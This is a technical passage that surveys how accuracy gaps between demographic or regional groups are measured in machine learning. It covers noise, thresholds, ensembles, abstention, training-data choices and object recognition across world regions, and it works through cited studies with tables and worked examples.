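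Under the 80% rule in American employment guidelines, there is evidence of discrimination if a disadvantaged group receives a favourable outcome, such as a job offer, at less than 80% of the rate of the advantaged group. Maheshwari and colleagues give this rule as one reason to prefer ratios to differences. Another is that a ratio doesn't depend on scale. If one model scores 1% and 2% for two groups and another scores 10% and 20%, the first looks fairer when measured by difference, although both models score half as well for one group as for the other.

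This argument is reasonable where proportions are what matters, but the second model's inequality affects ten times as many people. The 80% rule also works badly for accuracy, because accuracies of 99% and 90% pass it even though one group has ten times the error rate of the other. For choosing a diagnostic model, the difference seems the best default because it corresponds to a number of patients. It should come with each group's error rate so that readers can work out the ratios.

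### Gaps that come from noise

Measured gaps are too large on average, and the bias gets worse with more groups and smaller ones. The best group in a sample is partly the luckiest one, and the worst is partly the unluckiest. In symbols, if $\hat A_g$ is an unbiased estimate of group $g$'s accuracy, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_g \hat A_g-\min_g \hat A_g\big]\;\ge\;\max_g A_g-\min_g A_g.$$

Suppose a model is right for exactly 80% of every group, and a hospital tests it on 100 patients from each. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of four points. Although the true gap is zero, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracies is about 4.5 points with two groups, 12 with ten, and 18 with fifty. With 1,000 patients per group, the expected gap for ten groups would be about 4 points.

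Comparing two models on the same patients removes some of this bias but not necessarily all of it, because the noise is greatest when accuracy is 50% and smallest when it is near 0% or 100%. Suppose a new model raised the true accuracy of ten groups of 100 patients from 5% to 30% in every group. The expected measured gap would roughly double, from about 7 points to about 14, even though every group had gained the same amount.

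One precaution is to ignore very small groups. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) audited models that classify gender from photographs of faces, using groups that combine attributes such as race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories like glasses. They set a minimum group size before looking for the worst group. This reduces noise but can leave out the people the model serves worst, who may well be rare in the data. Another option is to pick the best and worst groups using one half of the test data and measure the gap between them on the other half. This prevents luck in the first half from inflating the result, though it can underestimate the gap if the groups picked are not truly the best and worst.

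The size of the gap also depends on how a paper defines it. The largest gap that Aslam and colleagues report is 26.4 points, but they subtract worst-group accuracy from overall accuracy, so the gap between the best and worst groups is at least that large.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers define the groups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used about 22,000 chest X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information, such as age, race or the angle of the X-ray, and from 61% to 92% across 15 groups that a clustering algorithm found. The 61% figure has a margin of error of three points, so noise doesn't explain it. But the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups, and the worst group consists mostly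 of images that the model flagged as enlarged. In that group, the model caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but also wrongly flagged 98% of the normal ones. Such a group is useful for finding faults, but its gap isn't comparable with a gap between men and women.

### Gaps that come from thresholds

Most diagnostic models give each patient a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also causes more false alarms. The AUC stays the same, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Two groups can therefore have the same AUC and very different true positive rates.

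The results by race in the study by Bissoto and colleagues fit this description:

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 87% |

The choice of measure even changes which group is worst served. The true positive rate is better for Black patients, but their false positive rate and accuracy are worse, and the AUCs are almost equal.

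A simple calculation comes close to these figures. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart in both groups, the AUC is about 0.86 for each group. If all Black patients' scores are then shifted up by 0.43 standard deviations, a single threshold that catches 43% of sick White patients catches 60% of sick Black patients, and the false positive rates are about 5% for White patients and 11% for Black patients. Other explanations are possible, but this one requires no difference between the groups in how well the model ranks patients.

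If the hospital lowered the threshold until the model caught 77% of sick White patients, it would catch 88% of sick Black patients. Without any retraining, the gap in true positive rates would fall from 17 points to 11, and the gap in false positive rates would rise from about 6 to 15. So when a domain generalisation method changes a gap in true positive rates, it may only have shifted the scores relative to the threshold. Reporting each group's AUC alongside the true positive rates helps to show whether this has happened. The gap affects patients either way, since their care depends on whether the model flags them, but a gap that comes from the threshold is much easier to change.

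### Measures that combine level and gap

Some researchers have tried to put accuracy and inequality into one number. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, propose the worst-plus-gap measure for comparing training methods. For $N$ domains, developers train a model $N$ times, each time leaving out one domain and measuring the error there. The score is

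$$e_{\max}+\frac{e_{\max}-e_{\min}}{N-2},$$

and lower is better. If the errors on five domains range from 15% to 30%, the score is 30 + 15/3 = 35%.

This formula includes the gap to allow for higher errors on unseen domains. Suppose the errors over all possible domains run from $a$ to $b$, and that the observed extremes each lie within $(b-a)/N$ of the true ones. Then the observed gap is at least $(b-a)(N-2)/N$, and the true worst error $b$ is at most the score above. This proof is for a single fixed model, so applying it to $N$ separately trained models also requires assuming that training on an extra domain doesn't raise the worst-case error.

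To test the measure, Hwang and colleagues built a version of the coloured-digits task with 101 domains, so they knew each method's true worst error. Worst-plus-gap picked the best of 14 methods in 25 of 36 runs, compared with 9 for average error. The researchers also correlated each measure's ranking of the methods with the true ranking on three datasets, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation averaged 0.66 for worst-plus-gap, 0.61 for the gap alone and 0.59 for the worst error alone. The worst error alone did slightly better than worst-plus-gap on the digits, as did the gap alone on pictures of cats and dogs. These datasets contain strong artificial shortcuts, which make averages misleading. On more ordinary images with added blur, noise and similar corruptions, worst-plus-gap still usually beat the average, but often by little.

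Hwang and colleagues penalise a gap between domains because it suggests that accuracy could be even lower in a new domain, so their penalty is not evidence that gaps are unfair. That reasoning doesn't apply to men and women, because these two groups are not a sample from a larger set. The formula would also divide by zero with only two groups.

Alpha-intersectional fairness, which Maheshwari and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant for groups of people. They were responding to differential fairness, a measure based on the logarithm of the accuracy ratio (or the ratio of another rate, such as true positives). It rates a model with true positive rates of 50% and 60% as fairer than one with 65% and 95%, although the second is better for both groups. Their alternative is a weighted average of the worst group's error $e_w$ and a relative term, with errors written as fractions:

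$$\alpha\, e_w+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{e_b}{e_w},$$

where $e_b$ is the best group's error and a lower score counts as fairer. But the relative term in this published formula points the wrong way, because $e_b/e_w$ gets smaller as the groups move apart. In their example it is 0.80 for the first model and 0.14 for the second, so the second model wins at every $\alpha$. They state that the verdict switches at $\alpha = 0.81$, which is correct only if the relative term is $1-e_b/e_w$.

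The mistake also affects the reported results. In the smile-detection experiment, the artificial examples improved the score at $\alpha=0.5$ from 0.26 to 0.16, and both scores match the published formula. With the corrected term, they would be about 0.58 and 0.56, so most of the apparent improvement disappears.

The corrected measure can still be useful, but it weights the gap heavily. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.75$ when mistakes harm some groups more than others or when data on disadvantaged groups is unreliable, 0.25 when no group is much worse off or the law requires similar outcomes, and 0.5 otherwise. In the hospital example, the old model scores better at all three settings. The new model scores better only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.82. Below that, the relative term outweighs the six-point gain for older patients, because the best group's error falls from 20% to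 8%.

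## Why one method helps some groups more than others

A gap widens when the best-served group gains more than the worst-served group, so explaining a wider gap means explaining unequal gains. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, divide each group's error into three parts. Suppose developers train a model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. For a given patient, let $\hat p$ be the probability of disease according to one trained model, $\bar p$ the average of that probability over all the training runs, and $p^*$ the best possible prediction from the patient's inputs. If $Y$ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, the expected squared error in group $g$ is

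$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat p-Y)^2\mid g]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\bar p-p^*)^2\mid g]}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\hat p-\bar p)^2\mid g]}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p^*-Y)^2\mid g]}_{\text{irreducible error}}.$$

Prediction error can be split into bias, variance and irreducible error. Bias is a consistent departure from the best possible prediction, which a shortcut can cause. Variance measures how much predictions change from one training run to the next. Irreducible error is the part no model can remove, as in Martinez and colleagues' analysis. Accuracy can be split in a similar way.

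A new training method can reduce only bias and variance, so two groups gain equally only if it removes the same amount of error from both.

### Few training examples

If the training data contains few patients from a group, the model's predictions for that group tend to have high variance. This leaves a lot of room to improve accuracy for the group, but it can also prevent a method from doing so.

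Suppose that training on $n$ patients from a group leaves its error $300/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points above the lowest possible, and that neither group's data helps the other. With 5,000 younger patients and 100 older ones, the excess error is 4.2 points for younger patients and 30 for older ones. Quadrupling both numbers reduces error by 2.1 points for younger patients and 15 for older ones, so the gap shrinks. If a new hospital instead adds 15,000 younger patients and only ten older ones, error falls by 2.1 points for younger patients and 1.4 for older ones, so the gap grows.

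A new method can have the same effect without new data. If it lets a model learn patterns that take thousands of examples to detect, the model may learn them for a group of 5,000 younger patients but not for a group of 100 older ones.

However, making up a small share of the training data doesn't always harm a group. Petersen and colleagues point out that if the same rule is best for every group, a model can learn it from the majority and apply it to everyone.

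### Less informative inputs and noisier labels

Some groups are harder to diagnose from the same kind of data. Breast tissue can obscure parts of a chest X-ray, and ultrasound images of obese patients are often lower in quality. Petersen and colleagues discuss a chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues, which found that models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). More X-rays of women would probably not have closed that gap.

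Suppose the best possible accuracy is 95% for younger patients and 75% for older ones, and a model at a new hospital reaches 75% and 65%. A domain generalisation method that removes half of each group's avoidable errors will raise these figures to 85% and 70%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 15.

Errors in the test labels can make a gap appear to grow when the true gap hasn't changed. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of a group's labels are wrong at random in a yes-or-no task. If the model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy is

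$$a(1-\rho)+(1-a)\rho=\rho+(1-2\rho)\,a,$$

so a true gain of $\Delta$ shows up as only $(1-2\rho)\Delta$. If 5% of younger patients' labels are wrong and 20% of older patients' labels, a true gain of ten points for both groups will look like nine for younger patients and six for older ones. This could easily happen in practice, because Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that label errors in standard chest X-ray datasets are most common among the oldest patients.

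Systematic label errors are worse than random ones because the model learns them. One commercial model used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how much care they needed, although some racial groups had lower costs because they had less access to care. If the test labels contain the same error, a method can raise measured accuracy for every group without correcting the error.

### A relation between inputs and labels that differs by group

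The same measurement can mean different things in different groups. Imagine a marker on a scan that is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both sexes. Men are sick if it is above 50, and women if it is above 30. A model trained mostly on men uses a single cut-off of 50, which is right for every man but wrong for the 20% of women whose marker is between 30 and 50.

At a new hospital with a different scanner, the model can read the marker in only half the images and guesses at random on the rest. It is right for 75% of men and 65% of women. A domain generalisation method that makes the marker readable in every image raises accuracy to 100% for men and 80% for women. The gap doubles from 10 points to 20 because the cut-off is still wrong for women. Petersen and colleagues suggest training separate models for the groups in such cases, or collecting additional inputs that account for the difference.

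### Features that mislead one group and help another

Doctors often insert a chest tube in patients with pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. The model then does badly on patients who have an effusion but no tube, and these patients matter most because their condition may be undiagnosed.

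A method that removes this shortcut could affect age groups differently. Suppose that at a new hospital, tubes are a reliable sign of effusion in older patients, but younger patients mostly have them for collapsed lungs. Ignoring the tube might then raise accuracy by four points for younger patients and lower it by five for older ones. If the same method also makes the model better at detecting the fluid itself, adding eight points for both groups, accuracy rises by 12 points overall for younger patients but by only three for older patients, for whom the tube was a useful clue.

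### The deep ensembles study

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several neural networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. It often makes predictions more robust on unfamiliar data, though it isn't specifically a domain generalisation method. Averaging mainly reduces variance, so it should help most where the networks' predictions vary most.

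In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2025), Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues trained 1,000 networks to see which groups benefit from ensembling. They built five ensembles of ten networks for each combination of five network architectures and four prediction targets. Three of the targets were age (under 40 or not), gender and race (white or non-white) in FairFace, a dataset of face photographs. The fourth was whether a chest X-ray from the CheXpert dataset was free of abnormal findings.

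They also tested the FairFace networks on UTKFace, a set of face photographs from other sources, which provided a mild distribution shift. Comparing groups by age, gender and race gave fifteen tasks in total.

On FairFace, averaging ten networks raised age prediction accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6%. The true positive rate had been 15.3 points higher for men than for women, and this gap (the equal opportunity gap) grew by 1.7 points. The results below show the changes, in percentage points, for all the face tasks using one of the five architectures.

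| Target and groups | FairFace accuracy | FairFace gap | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, by gender | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Age, by race | +2.2 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Gender, by age | +1.4 | −0.7 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| Gender, by race | +1.4 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Race, by age | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Race, by gender | +1.5 | −0.8 | +2.1 | −0.2 |

On the chest X-rays, the AUC rose by only 0.005. The gap in true positive rates grew by 0.8 points between age groups and hardly changed between genders or races. Across all fifteen tasks, the gap grew by at least half a point in seven, shrank by at least half a point in three, and changed by 0.2 points or less in the other five. The gap mostly changed in tasks where single networks already had a substantial gap, and these changes were larger with larger networks.

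Women also gained in the age task. Their true positive rate stayed flat while men's rose, but their false positive rate fell by more than men's. According to an appendix, accuracy rose significantly for both groups in every task, and neither group had a significant fall in its true positive rate or rise in its false positive rate.

This is a real case where a method helped every group while a standard measure of unfairness got worse. It doesn't show that the accuracy gap grew, because Schweighofer and colleagues show each group's accuracy gain only in plots and don't report the gap. Since women's false positive rate fell further than men's, the accuracy gap could have widened or narrowed.

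### Predictive diversity

Schweighofer and colleagues explain the unequal gains by predictive diversity, a measure of how much the networks' predictions differ. Let $p_n(y_k)$ be the probability that network $n$ gives to the correct answer in case $k$. For $N$ networks and $K$ test cases, the average diversity is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n(y_k)\Big)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n(y_k)\right].$$

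If two networks both give the correct answer a probability of 0.6, their diversity is zero. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.3, the average is still 0.6 but the diversity is 0.14. Diversity differed substantially between the groups in the tasks where the gap changed, but very little in the tasks where the gap stayed the same.

This explanation is partly true by definition. The diversity formula equals the ensemble's log-likelihood (a standard score for predicted probabilities) minus the average log-likelihood of its members, so a group with more diversity must benefit more on that score. It is harder to explain why the networks disagree more about one group than another.

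Two experiments with clothing photographs tested this explanation by manipulating diversity. The networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts, and each input was a pair of photographs. For one group, the pair was the same photograph repeated, while for the other it was two different photographs of the same type of clothing. Different networks could rely on different photographs for the second group, so their predictions for it were more diverse. Averaging the predictions raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but widened the gap in true positive rates between the groups from 8.0 points to 13.3. The group with repeated photographs had no significant change in its true or false positive rate.

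The other experiment replaced one group's second photograph with random noise and the other group's with a blend of noise and a different photograph. When the blend was all noise, averaging left the gap about the same. The effect grew as the photograph's share of the blend increased, reaching 5.5 points when there was no noise. These results fit the explanation well, but a second photograph also adds information, so the experiments don't completely separate diversity from the quality of the inputs.

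### Adjusting the thresholds

Schweighofer and colleagues removed the extra unfairness without retraining the networks by using Hardt post-processing, a standard method that chooses a separate decision threshold for each group. It works well on ensembles because their predicted probabilities match actual frequencies more closely than a single network's do, which makes the best threshold for each group easier to find.

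For age prediction on FairFace, the aim was to bring the gap in true positive rates between men and women back to the average for single networks, 15.3 points. The gap fell from 17.1 points to 15.7, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 81.8%.

The adjustment was less reliable under distribution shift. For UTKFace, the researchers chose the thresholds using faces from FairFace. When the networks predicted race and the groups were defined by age, the adjustment was meant to reduce the gap from 8.0 points to 5, but the gap grew to 8.6. A hospital using this method would therefore need labelled data from its own patients, which domain generalisation is supposed to make unnecessary. It would also need to know which group each patient belongs to.

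### Evidence that ensembles narrow gaps

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles. They averaged 20 networks on tasks with at least 100 types of object, and compared the ten types that a single network classified best with the ten it classified worst. With one common architecture on the TinyImageNet dataset, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 86.6% for the best ten and from 16.6% to 24.8% for the worst ten, narrowing the gap by about six points.

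Another test covered hair colour in the celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare. Accuracy for blond men rose from 9.4% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. In the object tasks, average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst types kept improving with up to 50 networks.

Ko and colleagues also attribute the unequal gains to disagreement between networks. On TinyImageNet, two networks disagreed on 33% of images of the ten types of object with the lowest accuracy, but on only 9% for the ten with the highest. The two studies agree on the mechanism but not on which group it favours. One likely reason is that they define groups differently. Ko and colleagues mostly chose types of object because a network did badly on them, and these types probably include many borderline images on which different networks make different mistakes.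 By contrast, a model can do worse on women for reasons that lead all ten networks to make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't correct.

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) found in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* that ensembles can also narrow gaps between the sexes. In simulated data, they made the task harder for women by giving some of them wrong labels. Ensembles narrowed the gap and raised accuracy for both sexes at every level of label noise, whatever the proportion of men to women. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men, whose accuracy was lower, and by 0.7 points for women.

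On chest X-rays, women started behind men but gained enough to overtake them. The gap was smallest with three networks, then widened in women's favour as more were added.

For the real datasets, though, Claucich and colleagues highlight a training mix of men and women where both sexes gained and the gap was small, so these cases aren't a random sample. Claucich and colleagues also measured accuracy, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues mainly compared true positive rates and, on chest X-rays, found almost no effect of gender anyway. The most plausible reading is that ensembles narrow some gaps and widen others, depending on where the networks disagree.

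### Models that abstain when unsure

In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. It shows how a change that raises average accuracy can help some groups less than others. It is not quite the same as raising every group's accuracy, because a group's accuracy after abstention covers fewer people than before.

Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five datasets where models rely on shortcuts. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related, they increased abstention until the model answered only half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On the celebrity photo dataset, average accuracy rose but the worst group's accuracy fell. On the other three datasets, the worst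 group's accuracy went up at some levels of abstention and down at others.

To explain this, they define a case's margin as the model's confidence if its answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, accuracy at a confidence threshold $\tau$ is

$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}.$$

Abstention removes the cases with margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different means, and the model abstains when its confidence is below 1:

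| Mean margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

The top two groups both gain accuracy, but the gap between them widens. The bottom group loses accuracy because the model is wrong more often than right in that group, and abstention removes a larger share of its correct answers than of its mistakes. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions, more abstention lowers a group's accuracy if that accuracy is below 50% without abstention, and raises it otherwise.

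Real distributions aren't always symmetric. For example, many of the model's mistakes on patients with pleural effusion but no chest tube are confident. Although its accuracy on these patients starts above 50%, it rises only at first and then falls as the model abstains more.

Group DRO largely solved the problem. It gave the groups similar accuracies before any abstention and made their margins more alike. Abstention then consistently raised the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. Group DRO requires a group label for each training example.

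A model's advice can also improve people's judgements more for some groups than for others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave participants a model's short lists of likely answers, designed to include the correct one about 90% of the time. When the task was to identify someone's occupation, the lists raised participants' odds of answering correctly by 34% for photographs of younger people, the group on which the model was most accurate, and by 8% for photographs of older people.

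The researchers then made the lists equally likely to include the correct answer for every age group. This raised the odds by 37% for younger people but lowered them by 9% for older people. The model has to produce longer lists for a harder group to include the correct answer equally often, and longer lists are less useful. The figures for older people aren't statistically significant, but the same adjustment made the benefits more unequal in an emotion recognition task, where ordinary lists had helped equally with both genders.

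### Which added data help which groups

When a model is less accurate for one group, retraining it on equal numbers from each group isn't always best. In the simulations by Claucich and colleagues, an even split between men and women worked best when the task was equally hard for both. As the task became harder for women, the best share of women in the training data increased, and the mix that minimised the gap also maximised overall accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, where the task was harder for men, training on 80% men narrowed the gap by 3.4 points compared with an even split.

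A group sometimes benefits from making up a smaller share of the training data. In an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease, Petersen and colleagues found that results improved slightly for both sexes when women's brain scans replaced some of the men's in the training data. They suggest that this can happen when the same rule works for both groups but one group's data is less noisy, so the model learns more from that group's examples.

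*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes a way to calculate how group sizes should change, which may not make them more equal. On a synthetic version of a bird classification task, this approach gave higher average and worst-group accuracy than a method that adds data to each group in turn and retrains the model to see what helps.

Adding data from other hospitals has less predictable effects, because the new patients can differ from the hospital's own. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, examined this with intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others raised accuracy for White and Black patients but nearly always lowered it for patients whose ethnicity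 was recorded as "Other". At a second hospital, accuracy improved for White patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black patients and those recorded as "Other", even when the additional patients came from the same hospital.

Tan and colleagues couldn't predict a group's gain from its share of the added data, how many of its patients were added, or how similar those patients were to the hospital's own. Chance may account for some of this, since each test used 400 patients and a group that made up 10% of them would have had only 40.

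A better guide was the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. This difference sets a minimum error rate. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 30%, at least 20% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Groups with a larger difference had lower accuracy, and a minority group's accuracy tended to rise when added data reduced its difference. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining added data with recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed frequencies.

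## Object recognition across world regions

The clearest published case of a gap widening while every group's accuracy rises comes from object recognition in photographs. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on pictures of household objects from around the world. Better models recognised more objects in both Europe and Africa, but accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and not all newer models follow this trend.

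The final version appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024). Its main results are the same, but its appendix adds experiments that help interpret them.

### How accuracy rose in each region

Researchers usually measure progress in object recognition by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 types of object. Variants of ImageNet with sketches, artistic renditions or unusual backgrounds test a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images. Richards and colleagues asked whether models that do better on these tests also do better on ordinary photographs from many countries.

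The study used two datasets. DollarStreet has 38,000 photographs of 96 kinds of household object or activity, from homes in 54 countries with very different incomes. GeoDE has 61,000 photographs of 40 types of object, supplied by internet users in 19 countries. For the main comparison, the researchers didn't train any model on either dataset, so it tests how models perform on data from new sources.

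The models ranged from small, weak networks to versions of CLIP trained on two billion pairs of images and captions. CLIP learns to match images with text, so it can label a photograph by choosing the best match from any list of names. Each model's gap was its accuracy in Europe, the best-served region, minus its accuracy in Africa, the worst-served.

On DollarStreet, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa grew from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the best. Accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa, so these figures imply gains of very roughly 29 points in Europe and 15 in Africa. The other regions also improved more slowly than Europe. Choosing models by worst-group accuracy would therefore select the best ones, while choosing by parity would select the weakest, even though they recognise the fewest objects in every region.

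Average accuracy on DollarStreet also rose less than accuracy on the standard tests. Each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.4 extra points on the sketches, renditions and unusual backgrounds, but only about 0.5 on DollarStreet.

### Why the trend is hard to interpret

The study compares successive models that differ in size, architecture and training data, rather than one model with and without a domain generalisation method. The trend is therefore good evidence that general progress can widen a gap while raising accuracy for every group, but it can't show what any particular training method would do.

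The tripling of the gap, from 5.4 to 19.1 points, also depends heavily on the weakest models, which may have small gaps only because they perform poorly in every region. ResNets, a family of standard image networks, already had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best-performing CLIP model had 17.0. So about two thirds of the increase occurs between very weak models and ordinary ones, where a floor effect is most likely.

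On GeoDE, by contrast, accuracy rose at similar rates in all regions, and a model's ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the gap between them. Smaller overall gains don't explain the difference, because average accuracy rose more on GeoDE (33.5 points) than on DollarStreet (18.9 points).

One likely reason is that GeoDE is easier. Its categories are broad, so as many as 25 ImageNet classes can count as correct for one GeoDE label, while each DollarStreet label has only one correct class. GeoDE probably also has fewer pictures from very poor homes because it relied on internet users, whereas DollarStreet's creators sent photographers to households chosen to cover a wide range of incomes.

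Income seems to explain a good part of the regional gap on DollarStreet. In the final version's appendix, Richards and colleagues compare one CLIP model's accuracy on European and African homes within the same income quartile. The gap was 6.6 points in one quartile and 8.7 in another, which is substantial but only about half the best CLIP model's overall gap.

The scoring may also disadvantage some homes. Most of the models can answer only with ImageNet class names, so the researchers matched each DollarStreet label to one class. "Roof" became "tile roof", "washing clothes/cleaning" became "washing machine", and "doing dishes" became "dishwasher". If a photograph shows someone washing clothes by hand in a bucket, a model that answers "bucket" is marked wrong. Such photographs are presumably more common in poorer homes, and a better model could score lower on them by describing them more accurately.

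This can't be the whole explanation, because the CLIP models classified images using DollarStreet's own labels and still had large gaps. But it does mean that comparing CLIP with the older networks mixes two ways of scoring.

### Robustness methods on the same network

Another experiment in the study comes closer to testing domain generalisation methods. Richards and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet-50 and compared it with five versions whose developers had tried to make them more robust:

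- AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each training image.
- Deep AugMix also uses a second neural network to distort the images.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match.
- Texture debiasing redraws training images in other styles, so that the network relies less on surface texture.
- Anti-aliasing changes the network itself, so that small shifts of the image affect its output less.

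All five versions were trained on ImageNet alone, not on several domains, but most of the methods are forms of augmentation, which is also common in domain generalisation. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on harder variants | DollarStreet gap | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.34 | 30.28 | 15.16 | 4.96 |
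| Deep AugMix | 76.73 | 32.92 | 13.53 | 5.22 |
| Texture debiasing | 76.73 | 31.13 | 16.20 | 4.70 |
| Anti-aliasing | 77.41 | 30.09 | 13.46 | 5.54 |
| AugMix | 77.53 | 32.51 | 14.22 | 3.10 |
| CutMix | 78.58 | 29.43 | 16.10 | 4.38 |

CutMix and texture debiasing both raised ImageNet accuracy and widened the DollarStreet gap by about a point. Texture debiasing is the more relevant case because it also raised accuracy on the harder variants, whereas CutMix lowered it. AugMix raised accuracy on both ImageNet and the harder variants, and it narrowed the gap on both geographic datasets. The other four methods narrowed the gap on one geographic dataset and widened it on the other, so a developer's conclusion about them would depend on which one they used.

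These figures don't include accuracy by region, or even average accuracy on DollarStreet, so they can't establish that any method widened the gap while raising accuracy in both regions. The wider gap with texture debiasing could mean that Europe gained more than Africa or that Africa lost accuracy, and higher accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show which happened.

Changes of about a point could also be partly chance. If DollarStreet's photographs divide evenly among its four regions, each gap has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Testing every network on the same photographs reduces the effect of this error on comparisons between them, but the study has only one network per method, and retraining a network from a different random starting point can change its gap.

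### Retraining on photographs from more countries

Richards and colleagues had more success with new training data. They started with a vision transformer, another type of image network, trained on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, which turns the features the network has extracted into an answer, on part of DollarStreet. They then tested the network on the rest of DollarStreet and on 20 types of object in GeoDE that also appear in DollarStreet.

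| Test data | Accuracy before → after (%) | Gap before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 23.5 → 76.8 | 17.1 → 5.5 |
| GeoDE | 65.4 → 77.0 | 4.9 → 1.6 |

The DollarStreet result is impressive but doesn't test generalisation, because the retrained layer was trained on photographs from the same collection. It had also learned the collection's labels, including that "roof" means "tile roof". None of the training data came from GeoDE, so only the improvement on GeoDE is evidence about an unseen domain. Even that improvement may come partly from the model learning to expect household objects instead of the many animals and vehicles in ImageNet.

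The study doesn't report accuracy by region here, but the table shows that every GeoDE region gained at least five points while the gap narrowed from 4.9 points to 1.6. A dataset's average accuracy must lie between the accuracies of its best and worst regions, so no region can have been above 65.4 + 4.9 = 70.3% before retraining or below 77.0 − 1.6 = 75.4% after it.

How much the gap narrowed is less certain. An appendix to the final version repeats the experiment with different amounts of DollarStreet data. With all the data, average accuracy nearly matches the main results, but the gap is 1.8 points instead of 5.5 on DollarStreet, and 4.3 instead of 1.6 on GeoDE. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the appendix is right, every GeoDE region still gained about two points or more, but the gap there hardly changed.

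Retraining also adds data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of geography. To isolate it better, the researchers ran an experiment, reported in the appendix, in which they retrained the network on a fixed number of DollarStreet photographs while raising the share from Western regions from 50% to 100%. The gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled. This supports their view that unbalanced training data causes much of the gap, though it doesn't show that balanced data would remove it.

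### Newer image models

Later studies mostly use encoders, which turn images into features that other software can use, including chatbots that accept images. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained encoders of three sizes on image-text pairs from the web. *DINOv3* (2025) compares two earlier encoders with one that learns from images without captions. The table shows the encoders' accuracy for the poorest and richest households in the test data. The two studies used different protocols and income groups, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

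| Encoder | Poorest group (%) | Richest group (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, small | 32.0 | 61.0 | 29.0 | 1.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, medium | 33.7 | 64.1 | 30.4 | 1.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, large | 34.1 | 66.1 | 32.1 | 1.9 |
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 3.4 |
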